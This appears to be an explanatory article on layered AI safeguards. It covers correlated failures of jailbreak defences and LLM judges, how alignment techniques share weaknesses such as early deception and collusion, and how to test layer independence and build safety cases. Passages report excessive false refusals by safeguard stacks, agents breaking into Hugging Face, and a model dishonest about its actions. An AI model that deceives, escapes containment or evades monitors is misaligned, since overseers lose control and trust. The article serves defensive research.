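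Comparison with the undefended model was just as useful for interpreting shared failures on individual prompts. The researchers gave 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The filter for improbable text and the early probe blocked none of them, so the outcome in both cases was whatever the model did by itself. Their results therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of the undefended model, although a correlation of 1 between two safeguards would normally mean that they have the same blind spot. Four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference on these prompts.

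Even a probe that blocks many prompts can add little protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, which also dates from 2023 but refuses more readily. The middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the outcomes had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, so nearly everything the probe blocked would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together and compared the result with a prediction, the share of requests that had succeeded against every safeguard separately. The table gives the results for Vicuna, from 300 attempts per stack.

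| Stack | Attacked as a whole | Predicted from separate attacks | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |

Almost all the protection came from the guard model, and adding the other six safeguards to it made no detectable difference. Without the guard model, those six together let through 57% of attacks, a modest improvement on the 65% that the best of them let through alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

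Multiplying the attack success rates measured for each of the six safeguards would have given about 14%, which is far too optimistic because it counts the model's own resistance six times. The model resisted about 26% of the attacks with no safeguards, and each safeguard's measured rate includes that resistance.

The prediction of 47% avoids this mistake but is still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance differences between runs could explain much of it. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The researchers' method would therefore predict 67% for two safeguards that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. Its predictions for the four pairs they tested were too low by a similar amount, 7 to 9 points. Their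 practical advice holds either way, because separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of prompts from the main search but 19% from a different automated attack, even though that attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt in one class of attack and none in another. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore make the wrong safeguard look most reliable. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can defeat a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage.

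The study was published in 2026 but used small models from 2023. The researchers chose Vicuna as their main model because it is weak, and measuring whether two layers fail together requires them to fail often enough. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests to Llama-2. The three comparisons between undefended runs on that model gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too unstable to serve as a baseline. The complete stack let through none of 300 attacks on Llama-2, which is reassuring but gives no information about correlation.

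The study covers single-message jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how safeguards perform over a long conversation. It also doesn't show how current commercial systems behave. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers checked 618 of its cases, including both harder and more ordinary ones, and found that the grader tended to undercount successes. Using the human labels instead didn't change the main finding about pairs.

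### False refusals in the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave Vicuna 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. It refused 8% of them without safeguards and between 8% and 39% with one safeguard in place.

When each of the seven safeguards ran alone, at least one caused a refusal on 60% of the prompts. By the set argument, the full stack should refuse the same 60% if each layer only refuses prompts and leaves the others' input unchanged. The stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had not refused with any single safeguard.

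This is stronger evidence of interaction than the attack results, because the harmless prompts were fixed and the result was identical in all three runs. The added instruction changes what the model is told and the aggregator changes the prompt, so neither safeguard is a restrict-only layer. Together they apparently made the model refuse requests it would have answered with either one alone.

On a separate set of harmless prompts, chosen to test for excessive caution, the stack refused 398 of 400. The refusal rate predicted from the separate safeguards was 90%, and the undefended model refused 16%. Most users would see a lower rate, because these prompts are much more likely to cause a false refusal than ordinary requests are. Used alone, the guard model let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless prompts. Adding six more safeguards brought no measurable gain in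 security and raised false refusals on that set to 83%.

The safeguards' thresholds also caused problems, because a threshold that suits one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another. The researchers had set the middle probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

Yang found no detectable connection between the attacks the rules missed and those the DeepSeek judge missed, but their false alarms overlapped. Each flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and 6 of those were the same, when chance would give about one. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit Ray's point that overlap on attacks and overlap on legitimate requests are separate matters.

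### Hard cases or shared blind spots?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that layers can fail together just because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Both 2026 studies tried to estimate how much of the correlation this explains.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71% on Vicuna, from 0.585 to 0.171, but by only 34% on Llama-2. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure it and how reviews were counted. Yang concluded that the data can't determine the true share.

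Part of the problem is deciding what "difficult" means. Suppose an action's difficulty is measured by how often other judges fail on it. If all the judges share a blind spot because they learned from similar text, every action in that blind spot will look difficult. The calculation would then attribute the joint misses to difficulty rather than to the judges' similarity.

A different kind of layer might easily stop an attack that is hard only for language models. In Yang's tests, the rules caught 52 of the 59 dangerous actions that one judge had missed, so most of those actions weren't hard to catch in general. Littlewood and Miller's model, in which each attack has a separate difficulty for each method of building layers, fits this result better than a single scale of difficulty does.

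### Errors that different models share

Several studies outside security suggest that language models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give 33% if a question had three equally tempting wrong answers. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which are the ones a company would most like to use as judges.

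According to Yang, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models are worse at overseeing one another when they share more errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how such similarity affects a panel that decides by majority. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

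The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model beat the panel on two similar tasks and on a test of judging which of two answers is better.

Kohli used a standard formula from survey sampling to express this as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

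effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind couldn't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This number isn't comparable to Yang's equivalent layers, because it describes a vote, while Yang's measure describes a stack in which any layer can block.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem here either. Two models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the pair with the most similar errors was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

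Agreement between the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together.

In this experiment, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main task. Finer measurements raised this to 13.5%, and on the other sentence tasks at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained. These results are compatible with the higher figures from the security studies, because a sentence pair that nearly everyone agrees on may still mislead most language models. Such a pair counts as difficult only if difficulty is measured using models.

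The results look better for layers that can each block an attack. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the sentence pairs, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. If these errors had been missed attacks, a stack that blocked any input flagged by at least one judge would have stopped most of the attacks a typical judge missed. It would also have refused every harmless request that any of the nine judges wrongly flagged.

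### Do alignment techniques have the same weaknesses?

The safeguards described so far are added around a finished model. Developers also try to make the model itself safe, usually by training it, and several companies describe their various methods as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. They reasoned about each method from published work and ran no experiments.

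They considered seven techniques:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: developers find the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
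- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and the combined results train the next system.

For each technique, they asked whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The technique might cost too much for developers to adopt. AI might become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump. A model might learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. AI systems might collude with one another. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the condition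 threatens the technique.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
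| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are cheapest to use today are vulnerable to nearly the same conditions, so combining them would leave most of those weaknesses in place. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Poor carry-over is the only condition that threatens both, apart from the uncertain cost of debate. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining these two, and on Scientist AI, which has the fewest known weaknesses but would be expensive to develop.

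The table doesn't give the probability of any condition, or how often two techniques would fail together if it occurred. A shared mistake needn't produce many shared failures, as Knight and Leveson found with their programs. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, so the large overlap they found isn't surprising. The same techniques would have looked more independent if the list had consisted of weaknesses specific to each one.

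Some of the entries are debatable as well. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that it is compatible with representation engineering. Since training-time defences can undo one another, two techniques with different listed weaknesses may still work poorly together.

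## How can a designer check that layers are independent?

A designer can review the design on paper for hidden couplings between layers, then test the assembled system to see how often the layers fail together. The review should come first, because a test reveals only the weaknesses that its attacks happen to reach.

Both checks require the designer to specify a harm and how it could begin. For the document store, the harm could be an outsider reading a contract. The outsider might start with a guessed password, a stolen disk or a stolen administrator account, and the company should consider each separately.

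### Step 1: list what each layer needs

For each layer, the designer lists everything that must work properly or stay secret for the layer to do its job. This includes services, machines, passwords, administrators, and any check that the layer relies on something else to make. The designer then lists what each of those things depends on, and marks anything that appears under more than one layer.

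In a first pass over the document store, the company finds that the gateway and the key server both rely on the identity service. The login has its own password list, but it could still depend on that service indirectly. Suppose employees who forget their store password get a reset link by email, and their email accounts rely on the identity service. An attacker who takes over the service can open an employee's mailbox, request a link and choose a new password, defeating the login along with the other two layers. The company would miss this dependency if it stopped after the first pass.

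| Must work or stay secret | Gateway | Login | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | yes | yes, through email | yes |
| Main administrator's account | yes | yes | yes |
| Backup server | no | yes, it has a copy of the password list | yes, it has copies of the keys |

The backup server also has copies of the encrypted files, so someone who steals a backup gets both the files and their keys. The encryption still works well against theft of the store's own disk.

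The company can remove some of these couplings by resetting passwords in person, keeping the backup keys somewhere else, and giving each layer a different administrator. If it keeps a shared service, it should assume that every layer relying on that service fails in any attack that starts there.

### Step 2: give each layer to the attacker

Next, the designer assumes the attacker controls one layer and asks what the others still stop. This is a harder test than assuming the layer is missing, because a layer the attacker controls can do things a missing one can't.

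If the gateway disappears, the login and the encryption still protect the contracts. But if the gateway decrypts traffic to scan uploads for malware, an attacker who controls it can record employees' store passwords and read every contract they open. Encrypting the connection all the way from the employee's laptop to the store would prevent this, but the company would then have to scan for malware somewhere else.

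An attacker who controls the key server has the keys but still needs the files, so the gateway and the login remain useful. If the attacker controls the store instead, the outcome depends on how the key server authorizes requests. The attacker can get every key if the server accepts any request from the store, but only the keys to files that employees open during the attack if it requires fresh proof from each employee.

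The designer should ask the same question about everything marked in step 1. For the identity service, the answer was that nothing else stops the attacker until the company changes how it resets passwords.

### Step 3: switch layers off and attack what is left

The company can now test a copy of the store filled with invented contracts. Suppose it runs the same 1,000 attacks against every combination of layers, and all 1,000 succeed when no layer is on. The invented results below show what to look for.

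| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeed | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 100 | |
| Login | 80 | |
| Encryption | 200 | |
| Gateway and login | 20 | 8 |
| Gateway and encryption | 90 | 20 |
| Login and encryption | 15 | 16 |
| All three | 12 | 1.6 |

The gateway and the encryption overlap heavily, which is to be expected since they share an identity service. Of the 100 attacks that get past the gateway, 90 also get past the encryption.

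The table also shows how many attacks each layer stops that the others miss. Removing the login raises the number of successful attacks from 12 to 90, so the login stops 78 that no other layer does. The same subtraction gives 8 for the encryption and 3 for the gateway, even though the gateway stops 90% of attacks when it is the only layer. Ordinary logs would not show this overlap, because the gateway blocks most attacks before they reach the other layers.

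A low count isn't enough reason to remove a layer. If none of the 1,000 attacks involved a stolen disk, the count doesn't cover the case where encryption matters most. The company should therefore keep a separate table for each kind of attack.

The results can also reveal interference. Suppose exactly 12 attacks got past all three layers when each layer was tested alone. If the layers don't affect one another, the same 12 should get past the full stack. If 20 get past it instead, and the result is repeatable, at least eight got through because the layers changed one another's behaviour. Running legitimate requests through the same combinations shows whether the layers also interfere by refusing too much.

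A designer can test all eight on/off combinations of three layers, but ten layers have 1,024. Testing the full stack of ten, then switching layers off singly and in pairs, takes 56 tests. The designer should also switch off shared services. For example, the gateway should refuse everyone if the identity service stops responding, and switching that service off shows whether the gateway admits everyone instead.

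These results apply to the system as it was when tested. A new supplier, administrator or software version can bring back a coupling the company had removed, so the company should repeat the relevant steps after each change.

### How chemical plants decide which layers count

In the chemical industry, layer of protection analysis makes a similar check part of the risk calculation. An analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a failed level controller that makes a tank overflow. A safeguard counts for that pair only if it is an independent protection layer, meaning that neither the cause nor another layer can disable it. It must also be reliable enough for the analyst to give it a definite probability of failure, and someone must be able to test it and record the results.

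Suppose the controller fails once in ten years. An alarm with an operator who responds to it fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. If the alarm and the valve both count, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose the alarm and the controller read the same level sensor. When that sensor fails, the controller and the alarm fail together, so the alarm no longer counts and the estimate for overflows from that cause becomes once in 1,000 years.

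The rule is deliberately simple. If an alarm shares a sensor with another layer, the analyst removes the alarm from the calculation instead of estimating how much the shared sensor weakens it. A typical diagram of a chemical plant has eight layers, from process design to evacuation of the neighbours, and the calculation for any one accident may include only a few of them.

### How aircraft engineers look for common causes

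Aircraft engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Where an accident requires several failures at once, the diagram joins them with an AND gate, and the engineers multiply their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers use *common-cause analysis* to check this in three ways.

*Common-mode analysis* checks whether the failures under an AND gate could share a cause, such as a design error, a manufacturing fault or a maintenance mistake. *Particular-risks analysis* starts with an outside event, such as a fire or a bird strike, and follows its effects through the aircraft. *Zonal safety analysis* covers equipment that shares a space. Engineers divide the aircraft into zones, check that the pipes and wiring in each zone follow the separation rules, and consider how a leak, a burst or a loose fastener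 could affect everything nearby.

United Airlines Flight 232 shows why location needs its own check. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. On 19 July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine burst. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the force of the failure broke the third. The crew lost all hydraulic control, and 111 people died in the crash at Sioux City, Iowa. A diagram of the systems' connections would have shown them as independent, but their lines ran close together in the tail.

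Programs can also share a zone, as when the document store's gateway and key server run as virtual machines on one physical server. A fire could destroy both, and an attacker who broke out of one virtual machine might reach the other. Neither program depends on the other, so the company could easily leave this coupling off its list in step 1 unless it also asks where each program runs.

### How many attacks a test needs

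Even if no attack in a test gets past all the layers, the true joint miss rate may be above zero, because the test may have been too small to include an attack that succeeds.

If the joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn), so qn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. A designer therefore needs about 3,000 attacks with no joint miss to support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a test of that size would produce one or more joint misses at least 95% of the time.

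| Attacks in the test | Upper bound with no joint miss | Upper bound with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

One joint miss raises the number of attacks needed to support a 0.1% bound from about 3,000 to about 4,750. The company should decide the size of the test beforehand. If it keeps adding attacks until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

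A cheap layer can reduce the cost of testing an expensive one. If an automatic filter misses 10% of attacks, the company still has to produce all 3,000 and run them through the filter, but the human reviewers who form the second layer only have to examine the 300 or so that get through.

The attacks must also be independent trials. If a tester writes 30 attacks and rewords each a hundred times, the layers may treat all hundred versions of an attack alike. In the worst case, the test provides only as much information as 30 attacks, and the upper bound is about 10%.

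Finally, the attacks must be representative of those the system will face, which is often the hardest condition to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Running the old tests more times would have lowered the bound on the kinds of failure the company already knew about, but not on the new ones. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper from November 2026 raised the concern that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

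### Why finding no correlation is not enough

A small test can fail to detect a real correlation between layers' failures, so finding no statistically significant correlation isn't enough to justify multiplying the layers' miss rates.

Suppose two layers each miss 10 of 100 attacks, and two of those attacks get past both. If the layers were independent, the expected number would be one, and two or more would occur about a quarter of the time, so a standard test finds no significant correlation. But the same data are also consistent with a joint miss rate of about 6%, six times the 1% obtained by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

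Showing near-independence takes much more data, and none of Yang's pairs of fixed rules and model judges passed a test for it. The designer usually doesn't need to show independence, because security depends on the joint miss rate. It's simpler to measure that rate directly and report its upper bound.

Even a very good bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

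To allow for this, the company can hire teams of skilled attackers, give them the design, and let them attack the assembled system. Each team counts as one trial. If ten teams of similar skill all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is about 26%, however many attempts each team made. Attackers with more skill, time or money could do better. Because the bound is this high even with ten teams, which few companies could afford, a system that has passed every trial still needs the checks on paper in steps 1 and 2.

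### How AI developers argue for their layers

In several safety-critical industries, companies present this kind of evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the argument relies on several layers, the company should explain why they won't all fail together.

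AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

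The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Several of the guidelines would help to keep these layers independent:

- Developers should attack the model's *sandbox*, the closed environment it runs in, and every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages. This is a way to find shared services that lead out of the sandbox.
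- They should keep records of the model's activity in storage that nobody can overwrite. The records then survive even if the model gets control of other systems, which is functional independence.
- Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to hide its intentions, and the monitors that read this reasoning would become less effective. The guideline therefore prevents interference between training and monitoring.

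IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that each of several senior reviewers should be able to veto a training run, which makes every reviewer a restrict-only layer. A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

The guidelines address how one layer could disable or weaken another, but they only give instructions for building a safety case and don't report results from one. Evidence of independence would have to come from a particular system, such as a count of how often monitoring catches a model that has got past containment.

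In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI said it then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and cut back always-on permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These changes remove the kind of coupling that step 1 is meant to find.

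OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this argument for layers: "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm". At each stage of development, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is a much better test of containment than a fixed list of attacks, because the models can adapt. But this is a description of how one layer is tested, so it doesn't establish how often containment and monitoring would fail together.

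The document also points to a dependence between layers. Monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions. A model that has learned to deceive has already got past the layer meant to make it behave well, and it may also be harder to monitor. This is plausible, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A monitor that checks the model's actions should be less exposed to this problem than one that relies on the model's own account.

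Layers may also become less independent over time as models take on more security work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of this work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models were trained on data similar to that of the models they watch, both may have the same blind spots.

Outside testers can help find such problems. OpenAI says Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including jailbreaks that worked widely against its monitoring systems. OpenAI set up special configurations to make the testing easier and used the jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitors. These reports are good evidence of particular weaknesses, but successful attacks alone aren't enough to calculate a miss rate.

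Anthropic's version of a safety case was a requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the policy as calling for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. A requirement to make this argument isn't evidence that layers are independent, and it doesn't list the layers. Anthropic could have met it either by measuring how often its safeguards failed together or by explaining each safeguard separately, and only the measurements would support multiplying the safeguards' miss rates.

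Counting the layers in a list of safeguards can be hard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five practices among frontier developers: filtering the training data, further training for safety, monitoring, controlling access, and evaluating models before release. The evaluations inform decisions about the other safeguards but don't themselves stop an attack on a released model. In a chemical plant's calculation, they would count as part of the evidence for a layer, not as a layer themselves.

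The AI industry also lacks an agreed standard for making these judgements. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and proposes that AISI work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

A designer could start by recording blocked attempts, because each one that gets past one layer and stops at another shows what the second layer adds. In reviewing OpenAI's guidelines, thezvi recommends treating a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when something prevents it. A company that records only the attempts that cause harm will learn when all its layers have failed, but not how often only the last layer prevented harm.
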